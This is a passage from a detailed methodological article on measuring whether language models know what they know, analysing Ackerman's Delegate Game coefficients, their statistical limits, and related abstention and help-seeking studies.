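The same 400 choices give a correlation of 0.25, which most readers would call weak, and an odds ratio of nearly 3, which sounds strong. The odds ratio sounds strong partly because people tend to read it as a ratio of probabilities. The model delegated 60% of the questions it had got wrong and 35% of those it had got right, so it was only 1.7 times as likely to delegate a wrong one. Quoting the two percentages is the clearest way to prevent this confusion. Readers also need to know whether a logistic coefficient is standardised. The second report gives standardised coefficients, which show the effect of a change of one standard deviation in the predictor. In this example, the standardised coefficient would be 0.51 and the unstandardised one is 1.02.

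In the final paper, Ackerman ran both regression and partial correlation, found similar results, and reported the partial correlation because it has "a natural maximum of 1", although the coefficient can't get that high in practice. A bounded scale still makes 17 models easier to compare than odds ratios would, because odds ratios have no upper limit.

### Comparing logistic coefficients

In logistic regression, adding a control can also change a predictor's coefficient even when the two variables are unrelated, whereas in linear regression the coefficient would stay essentially the same. Mood demonstrates this in *Logistic Regression* with artificial data in which intelligence and sex both affect whether a pupil goes to university but are unrelated to each other. Adding sex to the regression raises the odds ratio for intelligence from 2.24 to 2.69. This happens because logistic regression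 fixes the size of the unexplained variation. When an added variable explains more of the outcome, the scale of the outcome expands, and every coefficient grows with it.

An experimenter who adds controls in stages could therefore see the odds ratio for confidence rise, or fail to fall, merely because the new controls explain the choices well. Comparing the odds ratios of two language models is also risky. One model's may be smaller because confidence affects its choices less, or because unmeasured factors affect them more.

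Partial correlation does not fully avoid this problem. Suppose confidence correlates at 0.25 with the choice and not at all with a control variable, which itself correlates at 0.5 with the choice. Adding that control raises the partial correlation from 0.25 to 0.29, because less variation in the choice is left for confidence to explain. The semipartial correlation stays at 0.25, so it is a useful check when a coefficient rises after a new control is added.

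For many purposes, Mood's preferred remedy is the average marginal effect, the average change in the probability of the outcome for a small change in the predictor. In one of her examples, adding an unrelated variable raised the logistic coefficient from 0.63 to 1.01 but left the average marginal effect at 0.14. For a yes-or-no predictor such as correctness, the equivalent is a difference in percentage points. In the invented table, a wrong baseline answer raises the delegation rate by 25 points without controls and by about 19 after controlling for visible difficulty.

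*On group comparisons with logistic regression models* argues that worry about the problem of scale is usually misplaced. On this view, the problem matters only if the researcher is interested in an unobserved quantity behind the yes-or-no outcome, and the right response is then to measure that quantity better. For a delegation test, the quantity would be how strongly the model leans towards delegating. Someone who only wants to know which questions the model will hand over can ignore that leaning, but someone studying the model's internal state probably can't.

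### Fitting a straight line to a yes-or-no choice

The experimenter can often measure which way a model leans. If the model returns token probabilities, the experimenter can record the probability of the letter T in the game and use it in place of the choice. This doesn't cause the problem described earlier for confidence measured in the game, because the confidence proxy still comes from the baseline test. A question the model delegates with a probability of 0.51 then counts differently from one it delegates with a probability of 0.99, whereas at temperature 0 both are recorded as "delegate". Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise for a similar reason, since doing so rounds the model's probabilities to 0 or 1 and can increase the variation between questions.

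If only the choice is available, a linear regression can predict impossible values, such as a −5% chance of delegating a very easy question. This matters mainly when the model almost always makes the same choice, because the logistic curve is nearly straight when the model delegates between about 20% and 80% of questions.

The size of the coefficient also depends on how often the model delegates. Suppose entropy correlates at 0.5 with the model's leaning towards delegation, both are normally distributed, and the model delegates whenever the leaning passes a threshold. The correlation between entropy and the actual choice is then 0.40 if the model delegates half the time, 0.29 if it delegates 10% of the time, and 0.24 if it delegates 5% of the time, even though the link between confidence and the leaning is equally strong in all three cases.

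Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, warn that answering bias "contaminates" the phi coefficient, another name for the Matthews correlation. They recommend an AUC instead, which here would be the chance that the model leans more towards delegating a randomly chosen wrong answer than a randomly chosen right one. Computing the AUC requires a graded measure of that leaning, such as the probability of T. The AUC also leaves out the controls, so it can only supplement the partial correlation.

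The AUC is less free of bias in practice than in theory. Rahnev shifted people's confidence ratings up or down and found that higher confidence raised phi by 0.81 standard deviations on average and the AUC by 0.51. Both also rose when the task was easier, phi by 1.34 and the AUC by 2.29. Dividing phi by the value expected from an ideal observer with the same accuracy removed most of the effect of difficulty. This correction was designed for two-option tasks, so it doesn't apply directly to four-option questions.

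Logistic regression is better than a single correlation for describing a model's decision rule. Kumaran and colleagues used it to estimate the confidence threshold below which a model tends to abstain and how sharply its behaviour changes around that threshold. A single correlation can't separate the two. Suppose the log odds of delegating are $4 - 8c$, where $c$ is the top-token probability. The threshold is then 0.50, and the model delegates 83% of questions at a confidence of 0.30 and 17% at 0.70. Another model, with log odds of $1 - 2c$, has the same threshold but delegates 60% and 40% at those confidence levels.

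Logistic regression is also preferable when the delegation rate is very high or very low, or when the experimenter wants to predict individual choices. Partial correlation is more convenient for comparing many models or different confidence proxies. With either method, experimenters should report the delegation rate next to the coefficient, because a value of 0.2 from a model that delegates 5% of questions may reflect a stronger link than 0.25 from one that delegates half.

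### Many models and question sets

Ackerman tested 17 models on four question sets, giving 68 correctness-based coefficients. If no model used its confidence and the tests were independent, we would expect about three coefficients to be significant at the 0.05 level, and the chance of at least one significant coefficient would be 97%.

Holm's method deals with this by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest must be below 0.05/68, the next below 0.05/67, and so on, and the analyst stops at the first one that fails. This keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%. With 447 questions and one control, the largest coefficient would have to exceed about 0.16 to pass, compared with 0.09 for a single test. The more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results to 5%, which suits a survey of many models better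 than a claim about a particular one.

The correction has to cover every comparison the experimenter made, including unreported ones. Chandrahas (2026) used *evalci*, a free software library that implements these methods, to apply Holm's method to a published ranking of nine models on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 14,042 questions. After correction for all 36 possible pairs of models, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. Coefficients based on 447 questions are much less precise, so a ranking of models by their coefficients will usually contain many statistical ties.

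A significant coefficient for one model and a nonsignificant one for another don't show that the models differ. With 447 questions, 0.12 is significant and 0.07 is not, but the difference of 0.05 is far too small to be significant. If the two estimates are independent, the difference has to reach about 0.13. The experimenter should test the difference directly by drawing the same questions for both models in each bootstrap sample, computing both coefficients and subtracting one from the other. This accounts for any errors the two estimates share because they use the same questions. Comparing two samples from the same model, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does, is a useful check on the analysis. If the analysis often finds a significant difference between those samples, something is wrong with it.

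To summarise one model across several question sets, the experimenter can convert each coefficient to $z$, average the results with weights of $n - k - 3$, and convert the average back. Ackerman's four sets contain only about 950 distinct questions, each in two formats, so each bootstrap sample for the interval should draw both versions of a question together and recompute all four coefficients before averaging them.

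## Results in language models

Ackerman published his results in three stages between May and September 2025, each with more models than the last. The stages use different statistics, so their numbers are not directly comparable.

### The first two reports

In the first report, nine models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI played the Delegate Game with GPQA questions. Six of them were more accurate on the questions they chose to answer, typically by about 25 percentage points.

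A gain of that size doesn't require much self-knowledge. Suppose a model gets 45% of all questions right, and the correlation between being right and choosing to answer is 0.3. Its accuracy on the questions it answers will be 15 points higher than 45% if it answers half of them, and 26 points higher if it answers only a quarter.

Ackerman also estimated how much baseline entropy and baseline correctness affected the odds of delegating a GPQA question, after controlling for surface cues:

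| Predictor | Model | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entropy higher by one standard deviation | Grok 3 | 5.19 | 2.88 to 9.35 |
| Entropy higher by one standard deviation | "GPT4" | 8.13 | 2.92 to 22.64 |
| Baseline answer wrong instead of right | Grok 3 | 2.25 | 1.05 to 4.83 |
| Baseline answer wrong instead of right | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 5.12 | 1.78 to 14.75 |

The report calls the second model only "GPT4", without a version number. The figures for correctness are the lowest and highest among the models that succeeded at the game. For a model that got half of the questions right and delegated half, these figures would correspond to correlations of about 0.20 and 0.39. All the intervals are wide, and the one for Grok 3's correctness barely excludes 1, the value that would mean no effect. Entropy predicted the delegations of Grok 3 and "GPT4" significantly better than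 correctness did.

The results on SimpleQA were mostly negative. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 gained accuracy, but it barely did so, and surface cues could explain its choices.

The second report, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, covered 11 models and all four question sets. Accuracy gains were again much rarer on SimpleQA than on GPQA. But on every set, most models had a Matthews correlation significantly above zero. The highest correlation was 0.32, though surface cues may account for some of it.

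Ackerman then added controls in a logistic regression. Grok 3, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and DeepSeek Chat still had significant coefficients on all four sets. Claude models tended to do better than he expected and Gemini models worse, and GPT-4.1 did worse than the older GPT-4o. He suspects the differences between developers come partly from the later stages of training.

### Coefficients in the final paper

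The final paper covers 17 models from six developers, released between February 2024 (Claude 3 Sonnet) and August 2025 (GPT-5). (The list has 16 names, two of which Ackerman ran both with and without reasoning.)

Many of the correctness-based coefficients were significantly above zero, but none exceeded 0.3. If a model gets half of the questions right and delegates half, a correlation of 0.3 means that it delegates 65% of the questions it gets wrong and 35% of those it gets right. Even 0.3 is probably a slight overestimate for that model, because it is the highest of about 68 noisy estimates, and the highest of many such estimates is usually inflated by chance.

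The maximum is close to the second report's 0.32, which was calculated without controls. The two figures may come from different models or question sets, so their closeness doesn't show that the controls had little effect. In the final paper, few models had a significant coefficient on all four sets, compared with five of the 11 in the second report. Different controls may explain part of the drop.

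The entropy-based coefficients were higher, reaching nearly 0.5 for the best model. Most of the models for which Ackerman could calculate them had significant coefficients on both multiple-choice sets. He plots the values for individual models without listing the numbers, so anyone comparing a new model with a particular older one would have to read the older model's value off a chart or rerun his code, which is public.

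Neither the type of question nor the format of the answer made a statistically significant difference to the coefficients. For the correctness-based coefficients, the P value was 0.32 for factual versus reasoning questions and 0.08 for multiple choice versus short answers. For the entropy-based coefficients, which cover only multiple choice, the P value for question type was 0.59. With so few models, these tests could easily miss a modest difference, and the P value for format is close enough to the usual 0.05 threshold that another sample might give a significant result.

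The models had no advantage on factual questions, though Ackerman would expect people to have one. He suggests this may be because the models lack an equivalent of the hippocampus, the part of the brain that mammals use to recall facts explicitly. He had no human results on these tasks for comparison, and he lists a human study as future work.

### Newer and stronger models

More recent models had higher correctness-based coefficients. The trend was significant on every question set except SimpleMC, the multiple-choice version of the factual questions, where it just missed significance. Ackerman describes it on his conference poster as a trend over release date, but the charts in the paper order the models roughly by overall capability, and the slope appears to follow that order. Most of the newer models in this sample were also more capable, so the data can't show whether release date or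 capability explains the trend.

The entropy-based coefficients, which don't depend on correctness, also rose significantly, making it more likely that the newer models' choices follow their uncertainty more closely. The correctness-based trend alone is weaker evidence for this, because a stronger model's internal signal may be better at separating right answers from wrong ones. That would raise its coefficient even if the model used the signal no better than a weak model did.

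Consistency explains some of the difference, because weaker models changed their answers more often between the baseline test and the game. When Ackerman removed the questions whose answers had changed, the newer models' advantage shrank but did not disappear.

The trend also has two exceptions. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both released in August 2025, were the newest models in the sample, but they did poorly. Ackerman suggests that GPT-5's reluctance to delegate may have hidden some of its ability, and that something in Opus 4.1's training may have made it less reflective.

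None of these models is current. By November 2026, researchers were testing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026, *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*). If the trend has continued, today's models should have higher coefficients than any Ackerman found. But the trend is based on about 18 months of releases, and the last two data points don't fit it well.

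### Reruns with other seeds and a separate decision

Ackerman reran the Delegate Game for some models and question sets with different random seeds, which changed both the 50 examples and the questions in the game. The pooled coefficients stayed within the original confidence intervals. More capable models were again well above chance, and weaker ones had little or no measurable ability.

The version that separates the decision from the answer was a harder test. In the standard game, the letter T competes with the possible answers for probability, so the model might choose T merely because the remaining probability is split among the answers. Ackerman ran the separated version on some models that had done well in the main game. Their entropy-based coefficients generally remained positive but were lower.

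So competition between tokens probably didn't produce the whole effect, though it may have produced some of it. Ackerman thinks the slightly awkward instructions may also have confused the models. Because he picked models that had already succeeded, some fall was likely by chance alone.

### The Second Chance Game

In the Second Chance Game, the model is told that its earlier answer, which it cannot see, was wrong, and it must give a different one. Models change some answers just because the prompt is worded differently, so Ackerman ran a control in which he told the model only that its earlier response was "lost in transmission". His score is the increase in the share of answers changed over this control, divided by the largest increase possible. A model that changes 20% of its answers in the control and 50% in the game scores 30/80, or about 0.38. Many of the newer models scored above zero,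 but by Ackerman's account even the best changed their answers only half as much as they should have.

A model could also raise its score by guessing at random, picking implausible options or answering more erratically. Ackerman checked for all of these, and only GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 passed every check on both multiple-choice sets. In the second report, when GPT-4.1 changed an answer on the factual questions, it moved to its second choice from the baseline test 71% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from picking one of the other three options at random. The results differed from those of the Delegate Game, where GPT-4.1 had lagged behind GPT-4o in the same report. Grok 3 was among the better delegators in that game, but its entropy rose in the Second Chance Game, so more erratic answers could explain its score. These models were more likely to change an answer if they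 had been unsure of it in the baseline test. This fits poorly with the idea that any of them anticipate their answers as a person would, because an answer the model was sure of should be the easiest to anticipate and avoid.

### Replications and related studies

No independent group appears to have published a replication of the Delegate Game by early December 2026, and no one seems to have run it on models released in 2026 or reported the same partial correlations for another task. Ackerman's poster lists tracking new models as future work. All the published coefficients therefore come from one researcher's experiments. In their survey, Liu and colleagues treat his result as a possible exception to models' generally poor judgment of their own performance, and suggest that the ability may depend on the task.

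The closest independent test is the abstention study by Kumaran and colleagues, which has a similar two-pass design. GPT-4o, which Ackerman also tested, abstained on 57% of 1,000 factual questions. Its first-pass confidence predicted these abstentions about ten times as strongly as any control, including question difficulty and embeddings of the question text. The researchers used logistic regression, but their figures for confidence alone are roughly equivalent to a correlation of 0.37, within the range of Ackerman's entropy-based coefficients. The other three models gave similar results.

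GPT-4o's abstentions were much less closely related to whether it was correct. Its accuracy rose only from 63.7% on all the questions to 69.1% on those it answered. If its answers had stayed the same between the two passes, this would imply a correlation of about 0.1 between being right and choosing to answer. Ackerman likewise found higher coefficients for entropy than for correctness.

The comparison is limited because the two difficulty measures differ. The abstention study controlled for GPT-4o's average accuracy over 20 runs with the options shuffled, which measures how hard a question is for GPT-4o, whereas Ackerman's estimate measures how hard it looks. The embeddings may capture some of this apparent difficulty, but probably not all of it.

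Kumaran's later study, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), tested newer models, including Gemma 4 and a preview of Gemini Flash 3. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence. It later saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". The four models that answered without reasoning withheld wrong answers more often than right ones on both question sets, by 3 to 22 percentage points. These differences are small, in line with Ackerman's low correctness-based coefficients, even though seeing the answer again could have helped the models spot mistakes.

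Kumaran also found that the models' stated confidence predicted their choices better than it predicted whether their answers were right. The median difference in AUC was 0.13, compared with only 0.02 for token probabilities. Stated confidence still predicted the choices after he removed the part it shared with the token probabilities. So something other than the strength of the evidence for an answer affects whether a model stands by it. Kumaran interprets this as an internal readiness to commit to the answer, but it could also include how hard the question looks to the model, since stated confidence depends heavily on that.

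You et al. gave seven open-weight models 2,291 multiple-choice questions and let them either answer or consult an expert. In a regression that adjusted for the expert's accuracy and the penalty for asking, confidence measured in a separate prompt predicted whether a model asked for help, and this held for all seven. When waiting for the expert carried no penalty, the models asked for help on 38% to 98% of the questions in their least confident tenth and 0% to 52% in their most confident tenth. The regression did not adjust for surface cues, so this is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than a partial correlation controlling for them would be.

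The expert's stated accuracy had little effect on how often the same models asked for help. Raising it from 60% to 95%, with no penalty for asking, changed the rate of asking by between −4 and +6 percentage points, although a model maximising its expected score would have asked 42 to 72 points more often. Nearly all the models Ackerman tested delegated more to a better teammate, but they were mostly larger and saw the teammate's record on 50 questions instead of a single percentage. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol appear only in a second experiment with 46 models, which measured how often models asked for help at different penalties, but not whether their confidence predicted their requests.

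In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) let reasoning models either answer a question or call a tool, and inserted a sentence expressing confidence or doubt into their reasoning. The inserted sentence changed many choices, but in the typical experiment with open-weight models, only 42% of the changes suited what the model could do unaided. The median advantage over changing choices at random was just two percentage points. These experiments measure how models respond to an inserted sentence, so they don't show how well the models would have chosen without one.

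Ackerman's next study, *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026), tested 28 models on a different game. Each model plays a character in a short story, in a room where other characters move objects between containers. The model can ask a teammate where things are, but it loses half a point for asking. It should ask if its character left while others stayed behind, because its information may be out of date, but not if it saw the final placement. Without reasoning first, no model did notably better than chance, and newer models did no better than older ones. With reasoning, several recent models matched the ten human participants.

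The stories contain everything the model needs to work out what its character knows, so it can succeed without the kind of internal confidence signal the Delegate Game is meant to detect. A model could also fail at the stories and still delegate well. But models answering without reasoning showed no improvement, which is a reason not to assume that the upward trend in the Delegate Game has continued.

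## What a weak coefficient means

The highest coefficients that Ackerman found were 0.3 for correctness and nearly 0.5 for entropy. The scale runs to 1, but neither coefficient could have come close to that in his experiments, even for a model that made the best possible use of its confidence. A weak coefficient can have several causes, some of which have little to do with self-knowledge.

Ackerman calls the correctness-based coefficient "conservative" because it requires that a model have a confidence signal, that the signal separate right answers from wrong ones, and that the model use it properly. He considers the entropy-based coefficient more sensitive because it doesn't require the signal to separate right answers from wrong ones. If a model is as sure of its wrong answers as of its right ones, and delegates whenever it is unsure, its correctness-based coefficient will be about zero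 and its entropy-based coefficient will be high. A low entropy-based coefficient may still mean only that the token probabilities reflect the confidence signal poorly.

### How high the coefficients can go

Under a few assumptions, we can derive an upper limit for the correctness-based coefficient from the AUC, though Ackerman's paper does not calculate one. Suppose the model gets half of the questions right and delegates half, and the analysis has no controls. Suppose also that confidence is normally distributed among right answers and among wrong ones, with the same spread in both groups. Let $d$ be the distance between the two groups' means in standard deviations, and $\Phi(x)$ the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point $x$ standard deviations above its mean.

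1. The difference in confidence between a random right answer and a random wrong one is normal, with mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$. The AUC is the chance that this difference is positive, which is $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$.
2. A model that uses the signal perfectly answers the more confident half of the questions, so its cut-off is midway between the two means. It answers a share $\Phi(d/2)$ of the questions it gets right and $1 - \Phi(d/2)$ of those it gets wrong.
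3. With half of the questions right and half delegated, the correlation is the difference between these two shares:

$$r_{\max} = 2\,\Phi(d/2) - 1$$

| AUC | Right ones answered | Wrong ones answered | Highest possible coefficient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 0.60 | 57% | 43% | 0.14 |
| 0.70 | 64% | 36% | 0.29 |
| 0.75 | 68% | 32% | 0.37 |
| 0.90 | 82% | 18% | 0.64 |

In Ackerman's baseline tests, the AUC of the top-token probability was between 0.5 and 0.75. Signals in that range should produce a coefficient of at most about 0.37, and his best model's was 0.3, so that model may have been using most of the information its signal contained about whether it was correct. If its AUC was below about 0.71, then 0.3 is above its limit, and either sampling error inflated the coefficient or the model was using information that its token probabilities don't contain.

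The limit depends somewhat on the assumptions. If a model gets only a quarter of the questions right and answers only a quarter, the limit is 0.33 at an AUC of 0.75. Controls usually lower the limit further, because some of the signal's information about correctness is also in the question.

The entropy-based coefficient has a limit below 1 for a different reason, because the choice has only two values. If entropy is normally distributed and the model delegates exactly the half of the questions with the highest entropy, the correlation is only 0.80, since a question just above the median gets the same value as one far above it. If most entropies are close to zero and a few are large (an exponential distribution), the limit is 0.69. Ackerman compares his best value, nearly 0.5, with "a possible 1.0", but it is about 60% to 70% of the maximum for these two distributions.

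The difference between his two maxima is also unsurprising. With an AUC of 0.75, confidence and correctness correlate at about 0.43 under the assumptions above. If a model's choices correlate with its confidence at 0.5, and are related to correctness only through that confidence, they should correlate with correctness at about 0.2 (0.43 × 0.5).

### A signal that separates right from wrong poorly

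A low AUC in the baseline test indicates a poor signal. Ackerman found that the AUC tended to be lower for weaker models and did not differ significantly between factual and reasoning questions (P = 0.11).

*Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, the second report, described the areas under the curve (AUCs) as generally close to 1 on multiple-choice questions, and concluded that differences in the Matthews correlation would come only from how well models attended to their confidence. With AUCs between 0.5 and 0.75, though, two models that attend to their confidence equally well can get very different correlations. GPT-4.1 may be an example. Its entropy differed relatively little between right and wrong answers, and the report describes it as tending to be "either confidently wrong or uncertainly right".

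Lucky guesses lower the AUC even if a model knows exactly what it knows. Suppose a model gets 48% of four-option questions right, the average in Ackerman's multiple-choice tests, and either knows an answer or guesses at random. It then knows about 31% of the answers and guesses another 17% correctly. Even if its confidence perfectly separates the answers it knows from its guesses, its AUC is only 0.82. If it answers exactly the questions it knows, its correctness-based coefficient is 0.69.

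Grading errors can also shift the AUC. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, tested four small open-weight models on factual questions and first reported that confidence was more informative in the less accurate models. However, the automatic grader had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, mainly because it rejected those given inside longer sentences. After a partial correction, Mistral 7B's AUC fell from 0.855 to 0.792, and Cacioli withdrew the finding.

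A model whose token probabilities have a low AUC may still have a better internal signal of whether its answers are right. On common misconceptions, for instance, Cho and colleagues' probes separated right from wrong answers well, while token entropy did no better than chance. If a model could use such a signal, the limits in the table wouldn't apply to it.

### Answering bias

A model that knows which questions it would get wrong can still have a low coefficient if it rarely delegates. Suppose it would get half of the questions wrong and delegates 10% of all questions, choosing only ones it would get wrong. Its correctness-based coefficient is then only 0.33. The next table gives the highest possible coefficient at several delegation rates for a model that gets half of the questions right, with no controls. Like the limits above, these values are calculated from the stated assumptions, not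 taken from Ackerman's paper.

| Share delegated | Correctness, with perfect self-knowledge | Correctness, with an AUC of 0.75 | Normally distributed entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| 5% | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.47 |

With a realistic signal, a moderate bias lowers the coefficient only slightly. At an AUC of 0.75, a model that delegates 20% of the questions can still reach a coefficient of 0.30. The reduction becomes serious when the model delegates about 10% or less.

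The delegation rate alone doesn't show whether a model is biased, because a model with a weak teammate should delegate rarely. Ackerman therefore devised two scores that take the teammate into account. The first, teammate-weighted confidence, needs only baseline correctness:

$$\text{TWC} = \text{FPR} \times t - \text{FNR} \times (1 - t)$$

Here $t$ is the teammate's accuracy, FPR is how often the model answered questions it had got wrong in the baseline test, and FNR is how often it delegated questions it had got right. A positive score means the model answers too readily. The weights assume that the stronger the teammate, the worse it is to keep a question the model gets wrong and the less it matters to delegate one it gets right. Suppose a model answers 40% of the questions it gets wrong and delegates 35% of those it gets right. With a teammate who is right 80% of the time, its score is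 0.32 − 0.07 = 0.25. With a teammate who is right 20% of the time, the same choices give a score of 0.08 − 0.28 = −0.20.

As Ackerman acknowledges, this score mixes bias with calibration. A model that is often confidently wrong will answer many questions it should have delegated, even if it follows its confidence exactly. His second score, probability-weighted confidence, uses top-token probabilities instead of correctness. It compares each probability $p$ with the teammate's accuracy $t$. Let $A$ be the sum of the gaps $t - p$ over the questions the model answered although $p$ was lower than $t$, and $D$ the sum of the gaps $p - t$ over those it delegated although $p$ was higher. Then

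$$\text{PWC} = \frac{A - D}{A + D}$$

Suppose the teammate is right half the time. The model answers three questions, with top probabilities of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.45, and delegates one, with a top probability of 0.60. Then $A$ is 0.35, $D$ is 0.10 and the score is 0.56, which indicates a bias towards answering.

The second score has weaknesses too. A model whose only mistake is small still gets the most extreme score, 1 or −1, so experimenters should report $A + D$ as well. The score also treats the token probabilities as accurate. If a model puts 0.99 on every answer, right or wrong, $A$ is zero for any teammate below 99% accuracy, and the score can't show that the model answers too readily.

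Ackerman tested four OpenAI models on two question sets, each in two formats, and found a significant bias towards answering in all but one of the 16 cases. GPT-5 had the strongest bias, which may explain much of its poor result. He suspects the bias comes from the later stages of training, when developers shape a model's manner. In the second report, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the opposite bias and delegated too much. Grok 3 sometimes wrote that it was passing a question to its very weak teammate to find out whether the teammate might know the answer. In one such case, the average token probability of Grok 3's own baseline answer was about 0.74.

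The bias also depends on the type of question. Models in the second report tended to answer too readily on reasoning questions, especially when they weren't given answer options. Ackerman suggests that many models may be overconfident by default, and that seeing the options may help them recognize that they don't know the answer.

Cacioli's *Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, a newer set of tests, suggests that models can look much less discriminating in one format than in another. When they could withdraw an answer after giving it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 withdrew wrong answers 39 percentage points more often than right ones, and GPT-5.4 did so 28 points more often. When they could choose before answering, both models answered directly 98.6% of the time. This may not reflect a bias, since some of the questions were as easy as the chemical formula of water. A model that withdraws an answer may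 also have spotted the mistake by rereading it. Still, an experimenter who used only the second format would have seen almost no variation in either model's choices.

### A signal that changes between the two phases

The coefficients compare a model's choice in the game with its confidence in the baseline test, so they fall if its confidence changes in between. A changed answer is a visible sign of this, and the models Ackerman tested changed their baseline answer on nearly 30% of the questions they chose to answer in the game. Nothing in the game gives a model a reason to change its answer, so he attributes the changes to noise from the different prompt.

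The noise has the most effect where the model is unsure. In the second report, answers with higher baseline entropy were more likely to change. Models also tended to be less sure of their wrong answers, so those changed more easily, and the noise did not turn many more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. The balance was worst on SimpleQA, where a model that guesses again has almost no chance of being right, compared with at least 25% on a four-option question. Models whose entropy differed more between right and wrong answers tended to have a better balance of right answers gained to right answers lost.

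If a model's confidence in the game correlates at 0.7 with its confidence in the baseline test, the highest possible entropy-based coefficient falls from 0.80 to 0.56, even if the model follows its confidence in the game perfectly. The correctness-based coefficient falls if answers switch between right and wrong from the baseline test to the game. Suppose a model gets half of the questions right and chooses to answer exactly those it will get right *in the game*. If a fifth of its answers switch, equally in both directions, its coefficient is 0.60 instead of 1.

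Leaving out the questions on which the answer changed, as Ackerman did in one check, biases the result. The experimenter can see changed answers only on the questions the model answered, so this removes unsure answers from that group and none from the delegated one. Of its 400 questions, the invented model described earlier answered 80 it had got wrong and 130 it had got right. If its answer changed on 40 of the 80 and 20 of the 130, or 29% of the questions it answered, removing those 60 would raise its Matthews correlation from 0.25 to 0.36 without any change in its choices. The increase will tend to be larger for models that change their answers more. The weaker models were less consistent, which could partly explain why the newer models' advantage shrank in Ackerman's check.

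It is better to measure the consistency of every question, including the delegated ones. The experimenter can repeat the baseline test with the game's prompt and its 50 examples but without the option to delegate, then correlate the two sets of entropies. If the correlation is well below 1, the choices could never have followed the baseline entropies closely. The experimenter can then recompute the coefficient using confidence from the repeated test. If the coefficient rises substantially, the change of context had weakened the measured relationship.

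### Too little variation in entropy

Some models, especially those that reason before answering, have an entropy near zero on almost every question because they have already settled on an answer. Suppose a model's entropy is zero on 95% of the questions and 1 bit on the other 5%, and it delegates half of all the questions, including every one in that 5%. Its entropy-based coefficient is only 0.23. We cannot tell from this measure whether the model chose sensibly among the other 95%.

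This cause is easy to check with a histogram of the entropies. It doesn't affect the correctness-based coefficient, so if that coefficient is clearly positive while the entropy-based one is near zero, this cause is more likely. If the entropies are tiny but still differ, the experimenter can replace them with their ranks before computing the partial correlation. A top-token probability of 0.999 may reflect a less certain state than one of 0.99999, even though the raw entropies are almost the same. If most of the values are identical, ranks won't help, and the experimenter needs another measure, such as agreement between complete runs.

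### Failure to use the signal

Finally, a model may have a good signal but be unable to use it properly in the game. Ackerman suggests this as one explanation for Claude Opus 4.1's weak results, and the model's contradictory explanations of its choices fit it. Its estimates of the teammate's accuracy were reasonably good, at 36% to 38% when the true figure was 40%, but the scores it invented for itself seemed to vary to suit the choice. In one reply, it gave itself the same 36% as the teammate and stated that it had no confident knowledge of the topic. It still answered the question itself, on the grounds that there was "no advantage to delegating when our performance is equal".

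That reasoning leaves out the specific question. A model that is right 36% of the time overall should still delegate a question on a topic it knows nothing about. But like other self-reports, the explanation is only weak evidence about how Opus 4.1 made its choices. In a comment on his essay *Introspection in LLMs*, Ackerman says he reran the game with Opus 4.1 without the strict length limit, and that its performance remained "very marginal at best" although it often produced introspective-sounding text.

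Opus 4.1 doesn't return token probabilities, so Ackerman could not rule out that its signal was poor. An experimenter could estimate the model's answer probabilities by asking each baseline question many times, as Ackerman did for the smaller Claude models, and then calculate its AUC and entropy-based coefficient. A good AUC with a low entropy-based coefficient would support his explanation, if the model also delegated a reasonable share of the questions and gave stable answers.

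The team's score also indicates how well a model uses its confidence, since good use should raise that score above what the model or its teammate would get alone. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5's team did this on any question set, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. Most teams scored well below their more accurate member. However, the possible gain is limited. If a model and its teammate are each right half the time and the model's AUC is 0.75, the best possible choices raise the team's accuracy by about nine percentage points.

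### Telling the causes apart

Two hypothetical models show why the coefficient alone is not enough. Both delegate half of the questions and have a correctness-based coefficient of 0.10. The first has an AUC of 0.58, which limits the coefficient to at most 0.11, so it uses nearly all the information in its signal. The second has an AUC of 0.75, which would allow a coefficient of 0.37, so it uses much less. The first model should therefore have a much higher entropy-based coefficient.

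| Cause | Correctness-based coefficient | Entropy-based coefficient | Sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signal separates right from wrong poorly | Low | Can be high | AUC near 0.5 |
| Answering bias | Low | Low | Very few or very many delegations, and a bias score far from zero |
| Signal changes with context | Low | Low | Many changed answers, and different entropies under the game's prompt |
| Little variation in entropy | Can be high | Low | Entropy near zero on most questions |
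| Failure to use the signal | Low | Low | None of the signs above |

No distinctive sign shows that a model is failing to use the signal, so the experimenter should first check the other causes of a weak coefficient. Several causes may apply at once. For example, with an AUC of 0.75 and 10% delegation, the coefficient can be at most 0.24, and unstable answers would lower that limit further.

For tasks with two possible answers, psychologists have a standard way to allow for performance, which comes from signal detection theory. The measure d′ ("d-prime") is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average internal evidence a person has when one answer is correct and when the other is. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need for their confidence ratings to separate right answers from wrong ones as well as the person's do. Fleming and Lau define metacognitive efficiency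 as meta-d′ divided by d′. A ratio of 1 is ideal, and a ratio of 0.7 means that 30% of the evidence available for the decision is missing from the confidence ratings.

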